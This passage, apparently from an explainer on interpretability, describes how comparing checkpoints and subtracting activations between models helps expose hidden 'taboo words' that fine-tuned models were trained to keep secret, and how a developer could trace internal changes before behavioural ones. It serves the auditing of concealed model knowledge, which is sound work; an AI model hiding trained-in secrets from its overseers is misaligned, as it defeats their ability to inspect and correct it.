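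Checkpoints let an evaluator investigate what training changed. Subtracting one model's activations from another's removes much of what they share, which helped to expose the taboo words before the models had written anything. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, though the quality fell noticeably for the largest one. A series of checkpoints could also show a developer whether an internal change came before the change in behaviour.
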